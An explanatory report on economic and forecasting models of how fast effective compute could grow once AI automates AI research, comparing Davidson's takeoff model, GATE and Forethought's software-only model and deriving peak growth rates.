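# Peak growth rate of effective compute once AI automates AI research

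## What effective compute is and how its peak growth is measured

Effective compute is the physical computing power that AI developers use, multiplied by the efficiency of their software. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and anything else that improves AI without adding computing power. If a new training method lets a developer reach the same result with half the chips, effective compute doubles, just as it would if the developer had bought twice as many chips. Forecasters use effective compute to measure progress from hardware and software on one scale.

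AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI. The growth rate of effective compute matters most if they come to do all the cognitive work of that research (full automation). Better AI would then supply more research labour, which would produce better AI, and effective compute might grow much faster than it does now. Economists and forecasters have built several models of this feedback loop. The peak growth rate is the fastest pace that such a model reaches, usually given in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) per year. Few of the models have a published peak, so readers have to work out most of the figures from equations and tables.

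### The definition and its units

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, wrote the effective compute in the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one basic step of arithmetic. FLOP per dollar measures hardware quality, and multiplying it by the dollars spent gives physical compute. Multiplying physical compute by software quality gives effective compute. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

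Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum grows at the combined rate of its parts:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Suppose that in one year software becomes three times as efficient, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP, and spending triples. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 3 = 13.5. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), that is 0.48 + 0.18 + 0.48, or about 1.1.

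To convert a doubling time into OOMs per year, count the doublings in a year and multiply by 0.301, the base-ten logarithm of 2.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | 0.3 |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.6 |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 16× | 1.2 |
| 1 month | about 4,100× | 3.6 |
| 10 days | about 100 billion× | 11 |

Economists often use natural logarithms instead, which can mislead. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) takes 0.92 "log points" per year as the baseline rate of efficiency progress. Dividing by 2.303 gives 0.40 OOMs per year, or growth of about 2.5 times. Davidson's percentage growth rates follow the same convention, so a rate of 100% means growth of 2.7 times in a year rather than a doubling.

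### What it means for software to double

Software can't be counted the way chips can, so each model needs a rule for when software has doubled. The literature uses three such rules, which give different numbers for the same events.

Under the most common rule, software has doubled when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines effective compute this way. The rule fits Davidson's formula directly.

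Under another rule, software has doubled when a finished AI system can do the same work with half the compute. Tadepalli prefers this rule because the compute needed to run AI determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. Tadepalli's paper also uses "effective compute" to mean that supply of research labour, measured in human researchers, which is a different quantity from Davidson's. The compute needed to run AI need not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) infers from published scaling laws that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run AI by a factor of between two and four.

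Forethought, a research organisation, uses a broader rule in its simulations, where software has doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. The improvement can come from using less compute to run the AI, faster thinking or greater capability. Converting capability into a number of copies takes some guesswork. Forethought estimated that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the research workforce based on small machine-learning experiments, or 2.5 based on studies of human productivity, and settled on 2.

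That choice doubles the reported growth rate. Forethought assumes that training efficiency has recently doubled every 6 months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 8 or 9 months adjusted for improvements made after the main training run. The doubling time becomes 3 months when progress is measured in units of AI researchers. These doubling times correspond to 0.6 and 1.2 OOMs per year, but they describe the same progress. A simulated peak of 10 OOMs per year in researcher units would therefore be about 5 OOMs per year of effective compute in Davidson's sense, provided the factor of 2 still holds for software far more advanced than today's.

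### How fast effective compute grows now

Much of the older discussion compares peak growth with a normal rate of about 1 OOM per year. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give this rate for the decade before 2023, based on data from Epoch AI. Higher spending contributed about 0.5 OOMs per year, cheaper compute 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. Forethought still uses tenfold growth per year as its baseline, so "three years of progress" in its results means a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

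Physical compute has kept up that pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), or 0.7 OOMs per year. This roughly matches the combined growth in training costs (3.5× per year) and chip performance per dollar (1.49× per year), which multiply to 5.2×, although the price-performance trend starts only in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows total compute spending rising 4× per year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI.

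Software is much harder to pin down:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× per year.
- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, arrive at about 3.5×, or 0.54 OOMs.
- Epoch AI's February essay has a best guess of 10×, a full OOM, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16× to 60× from models released between 2023 and 2025.
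- At the low end, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) credits algorithmic improvements shared across the industry with a gain of only 7.5× over its whole sample period, during which frontier training compute grew almost 5,000×.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. A developer can catch up partly by training on a stronger model's outputs, which doesn't advance the frontier. The "Secret Sauce" figure excludes techniques that individual developers keep secret, which create differences of up to 61× in the compute needed for a given capability.

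The definition also has a problem, because multiplying software by compute assumes that an improvement helps by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments in which replacing an older network design with a modern transformer, the architecture of today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If many improvements behave like that, some apparent software progress comes from larger training runs and would slow down if compute stopped growing.

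Separate estimates put current growth at 0.7 OOMs per year for training compute and 0.5 to 1.0 for software, which add up to a baseline of roughly 1.2 to 1.7 OOMs per year for effective compute. Using Epoch AI's interval for software would widen that range to 1.0–2.4. The baseline looks faster than the old figure mainly because estimates of software progress have gone up; growth in training compute has barely changed. A simulation that holds compute fixed produces only software growth, so its peak should be compared with the software part of the baseline. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, so the 2026 rate probably includes some of the effect that the models are meant to predict.

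### Research effort, returns and the parallelisation penalty

Most of the models share one equation from the economics of innovation. With S for the level of software and R for research effort, it reads:

growth rate of software = a × R^λ ÷ S^β

More research effort, R, raises the rate of progress. Dividing by S^β accounts for each improvement making the next one harder to find. The constant a only sets the units. The models define R differently. Whitfill and colleagues count only compute for experiments, while Forethought combines it with cognitive labour.

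The exponent λ expresses the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 1, doubling research effort would double the pace of progress. Forethought uses 0.6, at which doubling effort multiplies the pace by 1.5. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why some loss is unavoidable. A second factory with the same design doubles output, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing new. Extra researchers help only to the extent that the work can be divided into different useful pieces and the results combined. A shortage of compute for experiments further weakens the effect of extra labour. Forethought gives labour half the weight in research, so its median exponent on labour alone, which it calls p, is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Doubling the number of AI researchers then speeds up progress by 23%.

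Growth also depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation above, r equals λ divided by β; where compute for experiments is fixed, p replaces λ. Before automation, r describes how much developers gain from hiring more people. After full automation, it determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, because the research workforce then grows with the software. At r = 1, each doubling of software adds just enough research effort for the next to take equally long, so growth stays exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last; if it is below 1, each takes longer, and growth slows but need not stop. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

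r determines whether progress accelerates, and p strongly affects how sharply. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software doubles the pace of progress p × (1 − 1/r) times. With r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, this is 0.18, so software must double five or six times for the pace to double once. If p were 1, it would take fewer than two doublings.

### Instantaneous peak and best-year growth

"Peak growth" can mean two things. The instantaneous peak is the highest growth rate at any moment in a model run, expressed per year. Best-year growth is the largest number of OOMs gained in any twelve consecutive months.

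The instantaneous growth rate can be much higher than the growth over a full year. If software efficiency doubles every ten days for a month, the instantaneous rate is 11 OOMs per year. But the month has only three doublings, so efficiency rises 8-fold, or 0.9 OOMs. If progress runs at 2 OOMs per year for the other eleven months, the total for the year is about 2.7 OOMs. Reports of the same simulation may therefore quote either 11 or 2.7 OOMs per year.

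Sources support different measures of growth. Davidson reports software doubling times at set dates before full automation, which convert into growth rates around those dates. Forethought reports the probability that a given amount of progress happens within one year or within four months, which is closer to best-year growth. The yearly figure is more reliable for most practical purposes, because an algorithm improves AI only after someone has trained or updated a system with it, and a burst of progress lasting a few weeks could end before a new training run finished.

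If r is below 1 from the outset and compute is fixed, progress is fastest at the moment full automation arrives and slows from then on. The instantaneous peak therefore equals the earlier rate of software progress multiplied by the initial speed-up.

When r stays above 1, the equation has no finite peak growth rate. With r = 2.5 and p = 0.3 again, and a first doubling that lasts a month, each later doubling takes about 88% as long as the one before. The fiftieth takes little more than an hour and a half, and infinitely many doublings take only eight and a half months in total. Software therefore becomes infinite on a definite date, and its growth rate rises without limit as that date approaches. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite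 time. Best-year growth has no finite peak either, because the year containing that date includes unlimited OOMs of growth.

No real system can behave like that, so modellers have to add something that produces a finite peak. Forethought adds a ceiling on software efficiency and lowers r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. The pace then peaks when r falls through 1. Trammell suggests that there may be a limit, at any given time, to how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. If that limit rises too slowly, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some components have little room left to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

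The modeller's choice of ceiling can matter as much as r does, and nobody has observed where the ceiling is. In calculations from Forethought's equations, with r starting at 2.5 and p at 0.3, the pace rises a little under threefold before it falls if the ceiling is 20 doublings away (6 OOMs), and almost twentyfold if it is 60 doublings away (18 OOMs).

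## The 2023 takeoff model and other models that include hardware and investment

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates software, hardware and spending together. Davidson built it to estimate the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Most of the growth rates below are therefore calculated from the durations and doubling times Davidson reports.

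### One time step of the Full Takeoff Model

The model repeats four calculations at every time step:

1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and the training budget to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Convert that figure into the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. In the best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36, counted in FLOP used with 2020 algorithms.
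3. Work out how much research humans and AI do between them. If higher spending doubles the research input and automation doubles it again, the total rises fourfold.
4. Raise software, FLOP per dollar and the training budget accordingly, then start again.

The distance between the two thresholds in step 2 is the effective FLOP gap, here 4 OOMs. Davidson's evidence for its size is weak. Progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about 5 OOMs, and comparisons of brain size suggest about 2. Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

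Step 3 produces the acceleration. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary on the model's website, sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. When AI takes over half the tasks in one of these areas, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running many more AI workers raises output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess for that limit, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. This is 1.25–2 times for 20% of tasks, 2–8 times for 50% and 4–64 times for 75%, so most of the speed-up comes late in the gap.

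Even unlimited AI labour wouldn't make research infinitely fast, because some tasks need equipment. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the equivalent of equipment is compute for experiments.

### How hardware, software and training budgets grow

Davidson estimated the returns to research from historical data. Each doubling of cumulative research spending has produced roughly 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar and about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. These figures are the returns r from the previous section, and both are above 1.

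Davidson expects investors and governments to "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate about 6% of tasks. Annual human spending on hardware research then grows at 17% a year instead of about 4%. The growth rate of cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10%, so FLOP per dollar at first doubles only about every three years. Software research grows at 25% a year, giving a software doubling time of 2.2 years before any help from AI.

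The training budget depends on how much the world spends on AI compute and how much of that compute goes into the largest training run. Davidson expects world spending to double every three years. The share going into the largest run roughly triples each year after wake-up, until it reaches a cap.

That rise in the share can happen only once. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share could grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that this room for growth would shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. If those three companies used all of it, their combined compute would rise only 3.3- to 5-fold, or 0.5 to 0.7 OOMs. The compute for a single training run could grow by more if the run displaced a company's other work.

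### Growth rates before and after full automation

Davidson first estimated growth with a toy model that leaves out AI automation. In this model, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs per year while the largest training run takes a rising share of the world's chips, and by about 0.4 OOMs per year afterwards. Davidson gives both "3X" and a growth rate of 72% for the rising share. Only the 72% figure fits the totals, because the difference of 0.3 OOMs per year means the share doubles each year rather than triples.

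In the full model, which includes more obstacles, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without automation and about 5 years with it. Dividing 4 OOMs by those durations gives average growth of 0.33 and 0.8 OOMs per year. These averages are approximate because the durations also depend on having enough compute to run the AI workers, though Davidson found that this was rarely a constraint.

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson's slides, gives a faster rate of 1.3 OOMs per year while crossing the gap, with 0.3 from spending, 0.2 from hardware and 0.8 from software. The slides also give an aggressive case of 2 OOMs per year and a conservative case of 0.5. Much of the difference from the main model comes from software. The slides double the previous decade's software growth of 0.4 OOMs per year, while the main model starts from a software doubling time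 of 2.5 years, or 0.12 OOMs per year.

An average over several years understates how fast growth is at the end. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs and reported median doubling times at fixed intervals before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. The rates below are converted from those doubling times.

| Years before full automation | Software doubling time | Software, OOMs per year | FLOP per dollar doubling time | FLOP per dollar, OOMs per year |
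|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 0.10 | 3.1 years | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 0.13 | 2.7 years | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 0.25 | 1.2 years | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 1.5 | 0.3 years | 1.0 |

Combined growth from software and hardware rises from 0.5 to 2.5 OOMs per year within a year. The total is rough because the software and hardware medians come from different simulation runs. It also excludes growth in spending. World output doubles in 0.7 years at that point, so a training budget that kept pace with output would add another 0.4 OOMs per year. However, Davidson warns that the model overstates economic growth because it ignores delays in putting AI to use.

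The rate one year before full automation isn't the peak. Davidson's summary gives no figure for the peak, but it says that the software line in the model's online playground goes "almost vertical" at the end of a run, as the model approaches AGI (AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional).

Davidson estimates that the first doubling of software after AGI would take a month or less, which converts to at least 3.6 OOMs per year from software alone. This fits the simulations, where the median doubling time is already 2.4 months a year before AGI. Growth in the best year would come near 3.6 OOMs only if the pace held for the whole year. Davidson thinks software would more likely than not keep accelerating until the total output of AI workers had risen by several OOMs. Expensive experiments or training runs lasting months could prevent this.

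### Sensitivity and criticism

Davidson tested which inputs matter most by moving each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. AGI training requirements had the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the parallelisation penalty and the returns to software research. The next largest effects came from how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy, how strongly unautomated tasks hold research back, and the extent to which longer thinking time can replace training.

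This ranking applies to the length of takeoff, and the ranking for peak growth could be quite different. Low training requirements shorten takeoff, but they could also lower the peak. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP to train, developers would have enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies by the time they could train it. If it needs less than 10^28 FLOP, Davidson thinks they might not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much.

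The model's starting growth rates now look too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2025 report card in which John Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found that Davidson had underestimated annual growth in effective compute. Davidson had called the assumed rate of software progress conservative, and wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. Current estimates of software progress, at 0.5 to 1.0 OOMs per year, are four to eight times the model's starting rate. If automation multiplied research speed by the same factor as in the model, growth just after full automation would be higher in the same proportion.

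The missing delays would instead lengthen takeoff. Davidson expects them to be short in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and less customer distrust than consumer products. Even so, Davidson's own forecast allows for takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations. It also puts the probability of a takeoff of under a year about 10 percentage points higher, mostly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly.

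### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

Davidson sets the growth of human investment in advance. In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner chooses investment instead. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training AI and running it. A computer searches for the plan that gives people the most valuable stream of consumption over many decades. If the gains from automation are large enough, the planner invests heavily long before they arrive.

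Effective compute in GATE means the world's whole stock rather than the largest training run. It grows according to a simple rule:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + new chips as a share of the stock − depreciation

Better software improves every existing chip at once, while better hardware helps only when new chips are made. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year. Expanding the stock quickly is expensive because factories and suppliers can't keep up, and the cost rises with roughly the fourth power of the rate of expansion.

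These costs strongly limit how much extra investment speeds up growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner in the default run invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. A rough calculation with GATE's equations suggests that if all of it went into chips, the stock would grow about sixfold in the first year. Software improves by 70% a year at the start, so effective compute would grow about tenfold, or 1.0 OOM. With $200 billion, GATE's estimate of actual spending in 2024, the same calculation gives 3.4-fold growth, or 0.5 OOMs, so spending 125 times as much only doubles the growth rate in OOMs.

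The largest training run could grow faster than the total stock of compute. At the start of GATE's default simulation, the world has about 10^28 FLOP per year available to run AI, while the largest training run has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Moving all of that compute into training for a year would make the largest run about 200 times bigger, a gain of 2.3 OOMs. Some of the fastest growth in GATE could therefore come from shifting existing compute into training, before AI has automated much work.

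Money has even less effect on software. A tenfold increase in research spending speeds up software progress by 38%. To reach 1 OOM per year from the starting point, the planner would have to spend about $25 trillion a year on software research alone, as much as the entire AI budget in the default run. GATE also has a low software ceiling, which is 4 OOMs above the 2025 level according to its table of default values and 5 according to the accompanying text.

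In comments that Epoch AI published as *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer objects that GATE in effect ignores superhuman AI, including its ability to do research faster or better than people. The reviewer found GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than their own median forecast. GATE's equations support this objection, because research in the model depends on money rather than on the number or quality of AI researchers, so automation speeds up research only by making the economy richer. Potlogea and Ho largely agree. They write that software could gain several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at rates such as 1,000% per year, so GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it.

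GATE looks too aggressive in other respects. Its default run has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. When they added investor uncertainty and assumed that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, initial AI investment fell from 24% to 15% of world output. Epoch AI puts actual investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says that it doesn't offer GATE's outputs as its own forecasts and that the numbers are less reliable than the general patterns. GATE is mainly useful here for showing that rapid growth in physical compute requires enormous spending and a supply chain that can absorb it.

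### Three feedback loops and their limits

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds and runs the factories that make chips. They expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last, because chip production needs advanced robots.

| Feedback loop | Main time lag | Room to raise effective compute |
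|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model; less for improvements made after training | About 12–13 OOMs |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to produce the chips | About 6 OOMs |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 5 OOMs on Earth |

The paper's summary gives 13 orders of magnitude (OOMs) for software, but the main text gives 12. The lower figure assumes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP to train. A person learns with about 10^24 FLOP, so matching the brain's efficiency would gain 5 OOMs, and Davidson and colleagues guess that software could become about 7 OOMs more efficient than the brain. The 6 OOMs for chip technology assume that chips approach a physical limit on energy efficiency, but the current type of chip has room for only about 2. Capturing all the sun's energy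 from space would add about 9 OOMs to chip production.

The lags affect how quickly hardware can raise the peak. At recent production rates, doubling the stock of AI chips takes about 12 months. If FLOP per dollar doubled every 0.3 years, as in the median simulation a year before full automation, most of the world's chips would still be older designs. Developers could speed up the largest training run by giving it the newest chips first.

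The loops with longer lags are also more likely to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone, setting aside regulation and conflict. If the software loop fades after about 3 OOMs, growth could slow and then pick up again as hardware research and robot-built factories take over. Effective compute could then grow fast more than once, and its growth rate could peak years after AI automates software research.

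In an appendix to the paper, Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. For software, they note that developers can make and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. For chip production, they note that a fruit-fly population can double its number of brains in days. Neither example shows that the pace could last. The known improvements to finished models are equivalent to 5 to 30 times more compute, which is only two to five doublings. Once these run out, the time needed to train new models would limit software progress. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that fruit-fly brains can't run arbitrary software as chips can.

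If effective compute doubled every day, it would grow by about 110 OOMs per year. At that rate, it would use up the roughly 23 OOMs of room for growth on Earth in 11 weeks. Growth in any one year therefore couldn't exceed about 23 OOMs, or about 12 from software alone, however high the instantaneous growth rate.

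## Forethought's model of progress from software alone

Forethought's 2025 model, which Tom Davidson wrote with Tom Houlden, simulates only software progress and holds compute fixed from the moment of full automation. It leaves out the hardware and investment that drive much of the growth in Davidson's 2023 model and GATE. The model is written as four lines of code.

A larger or faster AI workforce would speed up research more, so Forethought specifies both size and speed in its definition of full automation: AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. The model also assumes that nobody slows the work down to check that it is safe or to understand the results.

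### The update rule

The model advances one software doubling at a time. After each doubling, it updates two quantities:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − r₀ ÷ D

As before, r is the returns to research effort and p is the exponent on research labour. r₀ is the starting value of r, and D is the number of software doublings between full automation and the software ceiling.

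In the first line, each doubling of software also doubles research labour, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, but further improvements become harder to find, which divides that pace by 2^(p/r). The second line brings r down to zero at the ceiling.

Forethought puts the recent doubling time at three months, measured in researcher units. The median initial speed-up of 8 shortens this to about 11 days for the first doubling after full automation. At the median values of r and p, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first.

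### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting returns to research effort, r₀ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulations draw the ceiling from a uniform distribution and the other inputs from log-uniform ones, which give equal weight to equal ratios. The range for r₀ implies a 58% chance that progress accelerates after full automation.

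Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up comes mostly from asking AI researchers. Five of them estimated how much overall AI progress would speed up, and their average answer was 5×. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so it converts this to 10× for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28×. For AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, researchers estimated that having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40%. The forecast derives a speed-up of 21× from this.

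Forethought's equation gives a pace of progress 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast raises it by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Thinking speed has the larger effect because it isn't subject to the parallelisation penalty. Forethought chose a lower median estimate of 8× because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements.

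The ceiling rests on weaker evidence. Forethought makes the same comparison with human learning as *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, but assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28 FLOP rather than 10^29. Allowing for uncertainty, matching human efficiency would then gain 2 to 6 OOMs. Forethought then guesses how far software could improve on human learning:

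| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Training on far more data relative to the size of the network | 10–100,000× |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better data | 3–300× |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3–10× |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10× |

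These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 OOMs, but Forethought cut the upper figure to 10 because some of them might overlap. The total after full automation is 6 to 16 OOMs, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold growth per year.

### The instantaneous peak

The pace peaks when r has fallen to 1. The paper doesn't give a formula for the height of the peak, but one follows from the update rule. Each doubling adds p(1 − 1/r) to the base-two logarithm of the pace. Adding up these contributions as r falls from r₀ to 1 gives, to a close approximation:

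peak pace ÷ recent pace = initial speed-up × 2^(p(D/r₀)(r₀ − 1 − ln r₀))

The formula applies when r₀ is above 1; otherwise the peak is just the initial speed-up.

The formula depends on D, but the paper is ambiguous about its value. A footnote converts years of progress into doublings at four per year, which would make the median D 44. But in the model, software doubles four times a year at the recent pace, and Forethought counts two years of software progress as one year of overall progress. A year of overall progress should therefore equal eight software doublings, which makes the median D 88.

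Forethought's results fit a D of eight doublings per year better than four. With four, even the most distant ceiling would allow only 64 doublings, or 8 years of overall progress, yet 18% of simulations reach at least 10 years. A rough calculation with eight doublings per year also reproduces the reported 57% chance of three years' progress within one year, while using four throughout would give more than 70%. The value of eight is inferred from the published results, not from Forethought's code.

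At the medians, the formula gives a peak of about 10 times the recent pace of software progress, or 9 times if D is 44. A pace of 10 times is about 13 OOMs per year in researcher units, or 6 OOMs per year of effective compute in the training sense. The peak comes about four and a half months after full automation. By then the pace is only 1.3 times what it was at the start, so most of the peak comes from the initial speed-up.

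If r starts at 2.4, twice the median, the peak is about 60 times the recent pace of software progress with D at 44, and about 440 times with D at 88. The table below uses eight doublings per year and changes one other input at a time. All the figures are multiples of the recent pace, calculated from the formula.

| Input changed from its median | Peak if r₀ = 1.2 | Peak if r₀ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
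| None | 10× | 440× |
| Initial speed-up of 2 or 32 | 3× or 42× | 110× or 1,700× |
| Ceiling 6 or 16 years away | 9× or 12× | 70× or 2,700× |
| p of 0.15 or 0.6 | 9× or 14× | 60× or 24,000× |

The peak growth rate is proportional to the initial speed-up. The ceiling and p have little effect on the peak when r starts just above 1, because r soon falls below 1 and ends the acceleration, but a very large effect when r starts well above 1, because progress can accelerate over many more doublings.

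The largest figures have little practical meaning. At 440 times the recent pace, software would double every five hours, far faster than developers could train new models. And if the ceiling were 11 years of progress away, software could not gain more than 11 years of progress in any single year.

### Growth over a full year

Forethought reports its results as the amount of progress that fits into a given period:

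| Overall AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought advises trusting at most one significant figure, so its headline probabilities are 60% for at least three years of progress in a single year and 20% for at least ten. At the paper's baseline of tenfold growth per year, effective compute would grow by at least 3 and 10 OOMs respectively in the best year. Counting a year of progress as four doublings, as in the paper's footnote, would raise these thresholds to 3.6 and 12 OOMs. At the tenfold baseline, three years of progress within four months would average about 9 OOMs per year, but only for those months.

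With every input at its median and D at 88, software doubles about 35 times in the first year. That is a little over four years of overall progress, or about 5 OOMs of effective compute, so the median run's best year is only slightly slower than its instantaneous peak of 6 OOMs per year.

In a comment on Forethought's paper, the researcher Lukas Finnveden worked out which assumptions produce the two headline probabilities. If r stayed at 1, fitting three years of progress into one would require an initial speed-up above 6, a threshold slightly below the median of 8. Because of this, and because r is slightly more likely than not to exceed 1, the probability of this much progress is a little above half.

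The probability of ten years of progress in one year depends much more on r and the ceiling. Finnveden found that removing the ceiling raises it to about 60%, roughly the chance that r starts above 1. Setting r at 3.6 also gives about 60%, which is the chance that the ceiling is more than 10 years away. The probability is 33% if r keeps its starting value until software hits the ceiling, and about 18% if r falls steadily, as Forethought assumes. Forethought acknowledges that returns might instead collapse early if further progress needs huge experiments, or might hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling.

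Forethought concludes that, without a major change of paradigm, progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster than the recent rate. Thirty years of progress would need about 30 orders of magnitude of software improvement, which Forethought considers far too much. A new paradigm might produce the same gain in capability without as large an increase in effective compute. The simulations can't test this conclusion because the highest ceiling they assume is only 16 years of progress away.

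### How far away is the ceiling?

Some readers thought the range for the ceiling in Forethought's paper was far too narrow. One commenter asked why better learning algorithms should be worth 3–30× rather than 300× or 3 million times, since known physical limits barely constrain the number. The same commenter worried that the equations and simulations would make the forecast look better supported than it is.

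Davidson largely accepted the first point. He called the estimate for learning algorithms "especially ungrounded" and agreed that a much wider range would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. But he maintained that the paper had some evidence about the size of the explosion. Ten orders of magnitude would exceed the efficiency gains in machine learning so far, and r could fall below 1 well before software improved that much.

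Finnveden pointed out that the historical comparison uses a different measure from the ceiling. Epoch AI's largest well-supported gains, of about 2 OOMs, are reductions in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The ceiling concerns how much more capable a model could become with a fixed amount of compute, where there may be more room for improvement. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a distant ceiling.

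Davidson then reran the model after raising the upper limit on improvements beyond human learning from 10 to 16 OOMs. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

### Retraining, earlier automation and growing compute

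Forethought tested two changes to the model. One allows for the time needed to train new AI systems. Each time the pace of progress doubles, developers must use one doubling of software efficiency to halve the length of a training run. This makes both the acceleration and the later slowdown more gradual. The probability of ten years of progress in one year was 19% with this change and 17% without it.

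Retraining lowers extreme peaks. With r starting at 2.4 and D at 88, the revised rule gives a peak of about 280 times the recent pace instead of 440. Even this lower peak would require training runs about 35 times shorter than at full automation, so a three-month run would have to finish in less than three days. The variant assumes that developers could keep shortening training this way.

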